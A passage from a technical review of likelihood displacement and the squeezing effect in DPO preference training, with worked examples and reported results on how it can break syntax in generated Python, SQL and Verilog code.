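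The fall at each later token is small. Suppose there is only one alternative at each later position, and `*` and `+` start out equally likely. In units of the step size C, the log-probability of `*` rises by 1 and that of `count` falls by 0.005, so 200 such tokens would cancel the gain. But the gain shrinks as the model learns the distinction. Once `*` has a probability of 0.95 and `+` has 0.01, a step raises the log-probability of `*` by only 0.06, and 12 later tokens cancel it. From then on, if the shared ending is longer than that, each step lowers the probability of the whole chosen response.

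Yuan and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 small, trained to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response gained probability when the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative". It lost probability when both responses ended in "sentiment", and lost more when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those of some shared words were almost parallel.

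Edit distance did not predict displacement in UltraFeedback, but that result is weak evidence about pairs of almost identical programs, because the answers in that dataset mostly come from different chatbots and few pairs are near-copies. The SQL pairs of Liu and colleagues are probably closer to near-copies, since one model wrote both queries for the same question.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, started from a different question: where does the probability go? They first considered what happens when training only pushes one token down. With the hidden state fixed, a step of size s changes the scores z as follows, where y is the token that training pushes down and p_i is the current probability of token i:

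$$z_y \to z_y - s(1 - p_y), \qquad z_i \to z_i + s\,p_i \quad \text{for all other tokens}$$

The score of every other token rises in proportion to its probability, so the most likely token gets the largest boost. In this example with four tokens, s is 1:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
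| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down A, which the model often writes, spreads probability over the alternatives. When training pushes down D instead, D loses less than one percentage point, but A gains ten, nearly all of them from B and C. B, which could be a token the developer wanted to keep, loses almost a third of its probability even though training never targeted it directly.

Ren and Sutherland proved that when training penalises a token, that token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains. They call this the squeezing effect. The remaining tokens tend to lose more when the model is already confident and when the penalised token is already unlikely. Penalised tokens are often unlikely in off-policy pairs, because people or other models wrote the rejected responses.

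They looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, they tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and random strings of words. Nearly all of these probabilities fell. They also added up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position in each chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. These tokens do not necessarily form a good response, or even one the model would write, because each is predicted from the preceding text of the chosen response, not from the model's own output.

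An experiment supports their explanation. If the damage comes from pushing down unlikely text, making the rejected responses more likely before DPO should reduce it. They tested this by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before the usual DPO. Other responses lost probability more slowly, and the total probability of the most likely tokens ended lower. After four passes of DPO, this model's answers won 69% of comparisons against those of the ordinary pipeline with GPT-3.5 as the judge, and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku. More SFT on the chosen responses alone made probabilities fall faster once DPO began.

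The proof leaves out the upward push on the chosen response. At the first token where the chosen and rejected responses differ, this push and the downward push on the rejected response act in the same context, and their effects on all other tokens' scores cancel exactly. The squeezing effect therefore depends on the later positions, where the contexts differ. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation and leave the interaction of the two pushes to later work.

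Two later papers narrow down the cause. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already scores low. The DPO loss on such pairs is small, but it often still pushes the rejected response down too strongly. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as one phenomenon. It finds that pushing down rejected responses makes errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

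### The 3D-Properties account

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe the course of DPO training by three tendencies: a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, a degradation of DPO into merely suppressing rejected responses, and a dispersion of probability to responses outside the data. They derive these from the slope of the loss with respect to each response's probability. Write π⁺ for the probability of the chosen response and π⁻ for that of the rejected one. The ratio of the two slopes is:

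$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi^-} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

If the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.004, the same small change in probability affects the loss 100 times as much when it is made to the rejected response. As the rejected response's probability, π⁻, approaches zero (with β below 1), the loss's slope with respect to π⁻ grows without limit, while its slope with respect to the chosen response's probability approaches zero.

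This calculation overstates the imbalance, because training adjusts parameters and not probabilities. The DPO gradient shows that the slopes with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal in size and opposite in sign, and that both shrink as the margin grows. So the formula alone does not explain why the chosen response loses probability. Yan and colleagues add that the two responses often share tokens and patterns, which makes their gradients overlap, and this overlap explains the loss.

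In their toy experiment, a small neural network picked from ten responses to each of four prompts. Four of the responses were labelled chosen, four were labelled rejected, and two appeared in no pair. Early in training, the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. Later, the chosen responses also lost probability, while the two unpaired responses gained it.

They then trained two Baichuan2 models on maths problems with four combinations of on-policy and off-policy responses. GPT-4 graded the solutions, and these are the shares that got full marks:

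| Training pairs | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Both responses on-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Only the rejected response on-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Only the chosen response on-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Both responses off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The smaller model's results fit the theory well because it got worse whenever the rejected responses were off-policy, but the larger model's results do not, since it improved with fully off-policy pairs. The log-probability of rejected responses fell most slowly with fully on-policy pairs.

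### Where the explanations agree and differ

In all of these accounts, the preferred response loses probability because training pushes down the rejected response and the two responses share parameters. The accounts also mostly agree that unlikely rejected responses are dangerous, because their large gradients make the overlap condition harder to meet and because they produce the strongest squeezing.

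Another argument, which *MaPPO* (2025) summarises and credits to Rafailov and colleagues, does not depend on overlap. If responses come from the reference model, the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over them is minus the KL divergence of the reference model from the trained one, so it is never positive. Responses typical of the reference model must therefore lose log-probability on average, and SFT on the chosen responses makes those responses typical. This does not prove that the chosen response always loses probability, because the average covers everything the reference model might write, and rejected and unseen responses can account for the whole drop.

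The accounts disagree most about where the lost probability goes:

| Account | Where the probability goes |
|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | Tokens whose output vectors point in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected one |
| Ren and Sutherland | The token that was already most likely at each position |
| Yan and colleagues | Responses outside the data, at random |

The direction Razin describes and the most likely token Ren and Sutherland describe can matter together. In the three-token example, if the chosen token starts twice as likely as the rejected one, its probability falls immediately only when the third token starts above one in seven. If the third token starts at 1%, the chosen token first rises from 66% to 77% after one unit of movement, then drops to 53% after two. The third token gains probability because of the direction of its vector, and how soon the chosen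 token starts to lose probability as a result depends on the third token's current probability.

The evidence for random dispersion is weak because the toy network had only two unseen responses. Each started at about 2% probability, well below the others, so their gain in probability does not fit the simple form of the squeezing effect either. The network's shared parameters are a more likely cause.

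Ren and Sutherland expect on-policy data to make the problem milder, because the model already gives the rejected responses a reasonable probability, and so do Yan and colleagues. Yet the chat models that stopped refusing unsafe requests had trained on their own responses. The responses in each pair were very similar, and CHES measures this similarity. Sampling from the model therefore removes one cause of displacement but can leave the similarity between paired responses in place.

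### A few tokens carry much of the fall

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback and compared each token's log-probability with its value in the reference model. Most log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 in either direction. But for the token whose log-probability fell most in each response, the most common change was about −10, which makes that token about 22,000 times less likely than before.

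They conclude that a small set of outlier tokens accounts for much of the likelihood displacement, and suggest that this is why DPO can improve a model's answers while making the chosen responses less likely. They argue that low-probability tokens dominate the gradient and could therefore cause the largest shifts. They also point out that no existing explanation covers every method of this kind, since some lower the probability of chosen responses without using a reference model.

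The practical effect of an outlier depends on the token's starting probability. A fall of 10 in log-probability hardly matters for a token that started at 0.001, but it takes a token from 0.99 to less than 0.0001.

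## How lost probability becomes broken format and syntax

A chosen response can lose probability without harming the model's output. The lost probability goes to other tokens, and the output breaks only if some of those tokens make it malformed. After `print(total`, for example, a closing bracket, a comma or a plus sign can lead to a valid Python program, but a semicolon or the end of the reply cannot. Suppose the closing bracket's probability drops from 0.99 to 0.60. If the comma gains the difference, the programs vary more but can still run. If the end-of-turn token gains it, about 39% of programs stop there with an open bracket.

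### Harmless and harmful destinations

Moderate displacement can even help. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two related losses. They compared the likelihood of the preferred answers with a reward model's scores for the models' own answers. Higher likelihood did not reliably mean better answers, and slightly lower likelihood tended to make the output more diverse and to help on new prompts.

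They also identified two signs that displacement has gone too far. The first is a fall in the entropy of the ten most likely tokens. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread. With two candidate tokens, it is 0.19 bits when the preferred one has 97% of the probability, rises to 1 bit when they are equally likely, and returns to 0.19 bits when the other has 97%. Entropy that rises and then falls therefore suggests that other tokens have replaced the preferred one. The second sign is a fall in the combined probability of the top ten tokens, which means that the output is becoming more random.

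It is hard to predict which tokens will gain probability. Razin and colleagues could predict this from the output vectors for one-token responses, but they say it is difficult to describe in general for longer ones. Neither the direction of a token's vector nor its starting probability guarantees that the token is valid at that point. A model that writes Python well should still have some protection, because most of its likely alternatives will be valid.

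### Why code suffers more than prose

A misplaced comma in an essay affects one sentence, and the reader carries on. A parser rejects a whole program over one bracket, so every token has to be acceptable. If each step has a probability ε of producing a token from which the program cannot recover, the share of valid programs of n tokens is (1 − ε)^n:

| Chance of a fatal token per step | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 463 tokens |
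|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 63% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 1% |

The last column is the average length of coding responses in the preference data for Meta's Llama 3 models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

A small loss of probability on each of many tokens can therefore do great damage in code, though it hardly changes prose. If each of 300 tokens loses 1% of its probability to fatal tokens, 95% of programs break, although the log-probability of the whole response falls by only 3.

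The table simplifies by assuming the same independent risk at every step. Real risk is probably concentrated at certain points. A 300-token program with 30 risky tokens, each with a 1% chance of a fatal error, also has a 74% chance of being valid.

The calculation also assumes that software samples from the model's unaltered probabilities, but many systems restrict the choice of tokens. Shi and colleagues sampled only from the smallest set of most likely tokens that together held 75% of the probability. With that restriction, a token that would break the output never appears if it has a 1% chance and the correct token has the other 99%. Small losses of probability therefore matter most when sampling is unrestricted, whereas a drop in a closing bracket's probability from 0.99 to 0.0001 breaks the program under almost any sampling setting.

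### Structural tokens occur in both responses

Chosen and rejected responses both need brackets, line breaks, indentation and end markers, so these tokens appear in nearly every response. Once the two responses have diverged, training pushes the probability of these tokens up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one, as it does for the shared tokens in near-identical programs.

In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the overlap between two responses comes from common tokens. For each kind of token, they counted the occurrences that the two responses shared. In one set of chat answers, 50 to 53 kinds of token, depending on the tokeniser, made up 47–52% of the overlap. These included the comma, full stop, colon, closing bracket, equals sign, tab, newline, backtick and end-of-text marker. In another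 chat dataset, 69 kinds of token made up 86% of the overlap.

These tokens carried little information about which response was better. A reward model's choice matched the human preference 67.8% of the time when it was given the full responses, but 51.7% of the time, close to chance, when it was given only their frequent tokens. Leaving the frequent tokens out of the score also made the chosen and rejected gradients less similar at every checkpoint measured. However, the list of frequent tokens includes digits and words such as "the" and "and", so the result does not isolate structural tokens, and the researchers did not test whether the overlap breaks syntax.

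Im and colleagues provide more direct evidence that structural tokens lose probability. They listed the tokens whose log-probability fell by more than 2 during DPO on chat data:

| | OLMo-7B-SFT | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens examined | 55,261 | 58,655 |
| Tokens that fell by more than 2 | 1,016 (1.8%) | 2,880 (4.9%) |
| Of these, newlines | 197 | 117 |
| Of these, full stops | 24 | 135 |
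| Of these, special tokens such as end-of-text | 37 | 46 |

Common tokens will appear often in any such list, and Im and colleagues do not give each token's overall frequency, but a rough check suggests that end markers in OLMo lost probability unusually often. A response normally has one end marker. If end markers had lost probability at the same 1.8% rate as all tokens, the 37 cases would imply about 2,000 responses averaging only 27 tokens. Chat answers are usually much longer, so there were probably fewer responses and the true rate was probably higher.

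Newlines made up 19% of the large falls in probability in OLMo, which is probably more than their share of all its tokens. In Mistral they made up 4%, which could be their usual share. In both models, most of the tokens whose probability fell sharply were words or pieces of words, so the falls affected more than structure.

### Repeated tails and abrupt endings in Llama 3

The Llama 3 developers noticed this effect. Llama 3's chat format uses header tokens to show the source and destination of each message, and termination tokens to mark the end of a turn. When these tokens counted towards the DPO loss, the model could repeat the end of its reply or produce a termination token abruptly.

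The developers conjecture that tokens common to both responses give the model conflicting objectives, because the loss has to raise and lower their probability at the same time. They left these tokens out of the loss and also added a behaviour-cloning term, so we cannot tell from the finished models how much each change contributed. Old or borrowed training data is an unlikely cause, since most of the preference data came from the best recent versions of the models. The developers give no figures for how often either fault occurred.

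The conjecture can apply only to shared tokens that follow different text in the two responses. A header at the start of the reply follows the same prompt in both, so its terms cancel, but the terms remain for the termination token, which follows different answers. Suppose the model gives this token a probability of 0.95 after the chosen answer and 0.60 after a rejected answer that stops a little early. The upward push is proportional to 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and the downward push to 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. If the downward push carries over to complete answers, the model becomes less likely to stop after them.

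*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends the work of Ren and Sutherland, links the squeezing effect to repetition, because squeezing concentrates probability on text that is already likely. This could explain why a model that fails to stop repeats itself at the end of its output. Abrupt endings would need the opposite imbalance, with training raising the probability of stopping more than it lowers it. This could happen, for example, if the chosen answers stop where the model would normally have continued. Both explanations are inferences, since the developers reported only the symptoms and their general conjecture.

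### Correct code after the first difference

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* that DPO penalises correct code as well as mistakes. In their example, the chosen and rejected programs are each 17 lines long and differ only on line 16.

Let p be the shared code before the difference, a_w and a_l the two versions of the differing block, and s the shared code after it. Write Δ for the change in log-probability since the reference model. The shared beginning cancels, and the margin is:

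$$m = \left[\Delta(a_w \mid x,p) - \Delta(a_l \mid x,p)\right] + \left[\Delta(s \mid x,p,a_w) - \Delta(s \mid x,p,a_l)\right]$$

The first bracket covers the part that is actually right or wrong. The second covers the shared ending, and its last term widens the margin if the ending becomes less likely after the faulty block. Yet the ending is correct code. A mistake on line 16 does not make the return statement on line 17 wrong, so Ren and colleagues call this a negative reward for correctly generated tokens. (They avoid it by splitting programs into blocks and training on one block at a time.)

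The same ending also gets an upward push in the chosen program. A six-line example shows which push is stronger. This is the chosen program:

```python
def mean(values):
    total = 0
    for v in values:
        total += v
    n = len(values)
    return total / n
```

The rejected program has `total = v` on the fourth line and is otherwise identical. For the list 2, 4, 6, the chosen program returns 4 and the rejected one returns 2. Both programs parse and run. Assuming that `+=` and `=` are single tokens, one DPO step changes the chosen program's tokens as follows:

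| Tokens | Change in log-probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lines 1–3, and `total` on line 4 | No direct change | Exact: the terms cancel |
| `+=` | Rises | Proved in a simplified model |
| `v`, lines 5–6 and the end-of-turn token | Fall | Proved in a simplified model, if each is less likely after `=` than after `+=` |

The simplified model is the one that Yuan and colleagues used, in which the two pushes on each later token act on the same scores. If there is only one alternative at a position, the change in a later token's log-probability, in units of the step size, is:

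$$-2(1 - p_w)(p_w - p_l)$$

Here p_w is the token's probability in the chosen program and p_l is its probability in the rejected one. The factor (1 − p_w) is close to zero when the model is almost certain of a token, so training barely changes that token's probability. The factor (p_w − p_l) is further from zero when a token's probability depends on the differing line, which allows a larger change.

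The closing bracket in `len(values)` should lose little probability. If its probability is 0.99 in the chosen program and 0.98 in the rejected one, its log-probability falls by only 0.0002. The indentation of line 5 can lose more, because it ends the loop. The loop looks finished after `total += v`, but after `total = v` the model might give more probability to another line inside it. If the indentation has probability 0.90 in the chosen program and 0.60 in the rejected one, its log-probability falls by 0.06, which is 300 times as much.

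The effect of that fall depends on which indentation replaces the correct one. With eight spaces, line 5 stays inside the loop, and the program still gives the right answer for any non-empty list. With six spaces, Python reports an indentation error and does not run the program. The probabilities here are invented, and the formula does not determine which of these two indentations the model would write.

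The push is stronger after the faulty line, where the change is −2(1 − p_l)(p_w − p_l), or −0.24 for the same indentation. A model that makes the mistake on line 4 is therefore less likely to finish the program in the normal way. Before training, it would usually have written a valid program with a logic error, but now it may write one with a syntax error. This is an inference from the formula, and neither Yuan and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues measured this effect.

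The experimental support for these steps comes from other tasks. In the sentiment test by Yuan and colleagues, the chosen responses lost more probability when the shared endings were longer, which matches the direction of the prediction. However, their overlap condition, computed from the gradients of the whole responses, predicted that the probability of the chosen responses would rise. They suggest that the first-order approximation behind the condition was too loose.

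*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* tests the harm from penalising correct steps, using maths problems and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to a question and gives every token in an answer the same reward or penalty. One wrong answer in the thesis lists the primes below 30 correctly, then omits 29 when listing the odd ones and counts eight instead of nine. GRPO penalises the correct list along with the mistake.

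In an experiment with GRPO, researchers removed the penalty from the tokens in wrong answers that they estimated did most to limit the probability of correct answers. Correct answers then gained more probability than under ordinary GRPO, and more than when the researchers removed the penalty from the same number of random tokens. Penalising correct steps in a wrong answer can therefore reduce the probability of correct answers. The researchers did not test DPO or check syntax.

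In Ren and colleagues' experiments, plain DPO on whole programs did not cause a collapse. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model solved 88.4% of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, both before and after DPO. On the harder APPS problems, its score rose from 16.2% to 19.8%. These scores do not separate malformed programs from wrong ones, but widespread syntax errors would have lowered them sharply. Negative reward on correct code is evidently not enough by itself to break a model's syntax.

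## Evidence from code generation

Studies of DPO on code report results ranging from complete collapse to clear gains. Most measure only how many programs pass their tests. Two studies, one on SQL and one on the hardware language Verilog, also report how often the output runs or compiles.

### A score of zero on CodeContests

Xu and colleagues reported the worst failure. They trained Meta's code model, Code Llama 34B, on the Python programs in CodeContests, a dataset of competitive programming problems. Each preference pair was a correct and an incorrect program from the dataset, so the model had written neither. They ran DPO for one pass over the data with a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

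For the 10@1k score, the model writes 1,000 programs per problem, and the evaluators run them on the example tests in the problem statement. The evaluators then submit only ten of the programs to the hidden tests, and the problem counts as solved if any of the ten passes.

| Training | Validation problems solved | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.5% | 3.2% |
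| PPO | 19.7% | 22.4% |

In iterative DPO, the model writes new programs for the pairs, and test cases decide which ones are correct.

DPO must have damaged almost everything the model wrote, because a few scattered syntax errors could not produce a score of zero with so many attempts per problem. Even if a model had only a one in 1,000 chance of writing a correct program, 1,000 attempts would include at least one correct program 63% of the time. If syntax errors ruined 95% of programs at random, about 50 of the 1,000 attempts at each problem would still be intact. The researchers saw "many meaningless code snippets" in the model's output after the single pass.

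They do not report how many of these snippets parsed, so some may have been valid Python unrelated to the problem. They also do not plot the margin or the chosen programs' log-probabilities, and did not try a behaviour-cloning term. The experiment shows that plain DPO can destroy a code model's performance, but not that likelihood displacement was the cause or that the term would have prevented the collapse.

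The comparison with PPO is also uneven. Xu and colleagues developed a tuned version of PPO, trained it for 16 passes and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, while for DPO they varied the batch size. Before tuning, PPO also made the 34B model worse on another dataset, APPS, cutting the share of introductory problems it solved from 38.6% to 18.0%.

### Smaller losses on APPS

APPS contains programming problems at three levels of difficulty. Xu and colleagues used iterative DPO here and gave each model five attempts per problem:

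| Code Llama model | Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | SFT | 30.0% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| 7B | Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 7B | PPO | 29.4% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| 13B | SFT | 33.7% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| 13B | Iterative DPO | 33.0% | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| 13B | PPO | 36.4% | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| 34B | SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| 34B | Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
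| 34B | PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Iterative DPO scored below SFT at every model size and difficulty level, but it did not collapse as it did on CodeContests. The gap did not grow or shrink steadily with model size. On introductory problems, iterative DPO trailed SFT by 9.1 points at 7B, 0.7 at 13B and 4.4 at 34B.

The pairs were not all on-policy, despite the method's name. The model wrote five programs for each training problem, and if none was correct, the researchers used a correct program from the dataset as the chosen response. Even the 34B SFT model solved only about one in ten interview-level test problems in five attempts. If the training problems were similarly hard, most of those pairs had a chosen program from the dataset and a rejected one from the model. DPO can widen the margin on such pairs by making the model's own style of code less likely, whether or not the code is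 correct.

The reference model mattered much more than β. With the SFT version of the 13B model as the reference, DPO averaged 12.8% on APPS. With the pretrained version, it averaged 0.24%, although the pretrained model could solve 23.7% of introductory problems when given a few examples in its prompt. PPO lost much less from the same change, falling from 15.1% to 13.8%. Setting β to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 left DPO's average between 12.0% and 12.6%. SFT beforehand clearly helped on APPS, but DPO still failed with the 34B model on CodeContests.

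### SQL queries that stop running

The text-to-SQL experiments avoid the problem of borrowed pairs because each model wrote both queries in each of its pairs. Liu and colleagues trained ten models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on Bird, a benchmark of questions about large databases. Each model made eight passes over roughly 1,500 to 2,500 pairs, with β at 0.1 and a batch size of 64, which comes to only about 190 to 310 updates.

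DPO lowered accuracy in six of the ten models under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The changes were small, ranging from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.8 on 1,534 questions. When the researchers sampled 16 answers per question and averaged the scores, DPO improved all ten models by 0.3 to 1.9 points. On these figures, DPO was mostly ineffective but not especially harmful.

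The output statistics for Qwen2.5-7B look much worse:

| Training data | Stage | Queries that fail to run | Average query length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | SFT | 2.0% | 173 characters |
| Queries only | DPO | 19.6% | 219 characters |
| Written reasoning, then a query | SFT | 7.6% | 178 characters |
| Written reasoning, then a query | DPO | 5.1% | 182 characters |

The 19.6% figure is hard to reconcile with the same model's greedy accuracy, which was 58.8% before DPO and 59.0% after it. If both figures describe the same outputs, the share of correct answers among the queries that ran must have risen from 60% to 73%. That would require nearly all the broken queries to be answers to questions the model already got wrong.

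A likelier explanation is that the 19.6% comes from a later checkpoint or from sampled outputs. Liu and colleagues do not state which checkpoint or decoding method they used for that figure. They present it alongside a curve measured on sampled answers after each pass. In that curve, accuracy peaks and then drops while the model's implicit reward keeps rising. The figure is therefore better evidence of what can happen when DPO continues too long than of DPO's usual effect on SQL. It also covers only one of the ten models.

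With written reasoning before the query, DPO raised greedy accuracy in all ten models, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. The share of failed queries also fell, but it started higher and never got down to the 2.0% of the SFT model that wrote queries alone. The two set-ups differ in more than the presence of reasoning. The reasoning version had 16 solutions per question for SFT where the other had one, and its responses averaged 404 tokens instead of 44. (In the version without reasoning, adding a supervised loss to DPO brought greedy accuracy to 60.0%, but the researchers give no failure rate for that run.)

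### What the broken queries look like

Liu and colleagues show several failures from the model that wrote queries without reasoning. When asked how many superheroes of the god/eternal race are male, the model begins a normal query and joins the right two tables for gender, but then writes the conditions in Chinese. The Chinese phrases state the correct conditions, although the training data contained no Chinese. The researchers saw similar switches to other languages, including Farsi.

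In another query, for the average height of neutral superheroes, the model garbles the condition that should join two tables, then repeats the word "alignment" until the output ends. In a third query, about a blood test, it writes `AND NOT AND ISnumeric(laboratory.ldh)`, which is not valid SQL. Other queries have unmatched brackets or missing spaces.

These failures resemble the effects of likelihood displacement. The switch to Chinese keeps the meaning but breaks the query, much like the shift from "Yes" to other forms of "yes" in the one-token experiments. Repetition is an expected result of the squeezing effect. However, the researchers do not report whether the chosen queries lost probability, so this comparison is based only on the symptoms.

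In one query that would not run, the DPO model gave an exceptionally high implicit reward to a wrong token that never appeared in the training data, so DPO must have made that token much more likely. In this case, at least, DPO moved probability to text outside the preference pairs.

### Compile rates for Verilog

Verilog is a language for describing digital circuits. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from Verification*, used plain DPO to train Verilog models to write circuits that behave correctly. After SFT, each model wrote two versions of every circuit. The researchers used a testbench, which feeds inputs to a circuit and checks its outputs, to pick the version that passed more test cases. They discarded any pair in which either version failed to compile.

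This left between 1,782 and 2,267 pairs per model. DPO made ten passes over them at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the rate in the CodeContests experiment. These are the shares of single attempts that compiled, on two benchmarks:

| Model | RTLLM v2, after SFT | RTLLM v2, after DPO | VerilogEval v2, after SFT | VerilogEval v2, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 83.3% | 79.0% | 93.7% | 92.0% |
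| CodeLlama 7B | 86.7% | 88.0% | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 88.6% | 90.6% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| CodeQwen 7B | 93.9% | 92.7% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 92.3% | 90.1% | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 95.2% | 85.2% | 96.6% | 96.8% |

In ten of the twelve comparisons, the compile rate changed by at most 2.2 points. The share of functionally correct code rose in all twelve, though sometimes by less than a point. DPO can evidently leave syntax intact without a supervised term, even over ten passes.

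The largest exception is Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, whose compile rate on RTLLM v2 fell by ten points. Its share of correct circuits on the same benchmark rose from 53.8% to 55.2%, so the correctness score alone would not have revealed the drop. The size of the drop is uncertain because RTLLM v2 has only 50 designs and the researchers reported the best result from three sampling temperatures. The compile rate and the correctness score may come from different temperatures.

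### Syntax errors as rejected responses

An obvious way to protect syntax would be to include broken code among the rejected responses. Wang and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. They added pairs in which the chosen version compiled and the rejected one did not, which raised the total from 1,796 pairs to 3,560. The results are the shares of problems solved within one, five or ten attempts:

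| Benchmark | Training | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTLLM v2 | SFT | 49.8% | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| RTLLM v2 | DPO, both versions compile | 52.4% | 66.4% | 69.0% |
| RTLLM v2 | DPO, with syntax-error pairs | 49.3% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| VerilogEval v2 | SFT | 47.8% | 64.3% | 69.1% |
| VerilogEval v2 | DPO, both versions compile | 49.3% | 64.7% | 69.5% |
| VerilogEval v2 | DPO, with syntax-error pairs | 47.6% | 58.3% | 64.6% |

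The syntax-error pairs eliminated the gains from DPO. With one attempt, the model did about as well as it had after SFT, but with five attempts it did worse by 3.0 points on one benchmark and 6.0 on the other. Extra attempts helped less than before, which suggests that the model's answers had become less varied.

Either the penalty on the correct parts of a broken design or the longer training could explain the result, since doubling the number of pairs also doubles the number of training updates over ten passes. The researchers report no compile rate for this run. The extra pairs may have reduced syntax errors while doing more harm elsewhere.

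### Pairs made by repairing a program

*Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested DPO on pairs of nearly identical programs. GPT-4o wrote a program and used the error messages to repair it until it passed its tests. The final version became the chosen response, and an earlier version became the rejected one. The models trained for three passes over 59,000 such pairs. The learning rate for the 7B models was 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate Xu and colleagues used.

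They compared plain DPO with their own method, Target-DPO, which raises the probability of the whole chosen program but lowers the probability of only those lines in the rejected program that differ from it. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a base model without instruction training. Each figure is the average of four scores, from HumanEval, MBPP (another set of short Python problems), and two versions of BigCodeBench, whose tasks require calls to software libraries.

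| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.3% |
| SFT on the chosen programs | 63.0% |
| Plain DPO | 48.7% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 48.9% |
| Target-DPO | 64.0% |
| Target-DPO with a supervised term | 65.0% |

SFT on the chosen programs raised the average by almost ten points, while plain DPO with the same programs lowered it by almost five, so poor chosen programs cannot explain the loss. Limiting the penalty to the differing lines improved the result by about 15 points, which supports the view that penalising correct code does harm. Adding the supervised term to plain DPO made almost no difference here.

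Plain DPO raised this model's HumanEval score from 61.6% to 71.3%, which could not have happened if most of its Python no longer parsed, so it did not cause a general breakdown of syntax. The losses came on other benchmarks, including the BigCodeBench version with plain-language instructions, where the score fell from 40.2% to 28.5%.

Instruction-tuned models changed less. DeepSeek-Coder-7B's average across nine scores stayed at 45.5% with plain DPO, while CodeQwen1.5-7B's fell from 49.3% to 47.0%. Target-DPO raised the averages to 48.8% and 52.5%, respectively.

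The upward push on the whole chosen program also seems to matter. When Wu and colleagues limited both the upward and downward pushes to the lines that differed, the model lost so much of its basic coding ability that it could not perform properly on the benchmarks. They do not report how many of its programs parsed. For other runs, they counted common run-time errors on BigCodeBench, such as accessing a missing attribute or dictionary key, and found 369 after DPO with the supervised term and 308 after Target-DPO with it. These errors occurred in programs that parsed, so the counts provide little information about syntax.

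The choice of pairs can also reverse the effect of DPO. The same researchers reproduced Code-Optimise, a method that builds pairs by sampling many solutions and testing them, using GPT-4o to generate the solutions. DPO on these pairs raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average across nine scores from 43.9% to 48.9%, whereas DPO on the repaired programs lowered it to 41.1%. The two instruction-trained models scored slightly lower after DPO on the Code-Optimise pairs than before it, so neither kind of pair was better for every model.

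Reported gains are clearer for other methods that judge sampled programs by running tests. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solves 47.6% of HumanEval before preference training. Wu and colleagues list 56.7% with PLUM and 59.8% with CodeDPO, taking both figures from the original papers.

### Less likely chosen programs, but better scores

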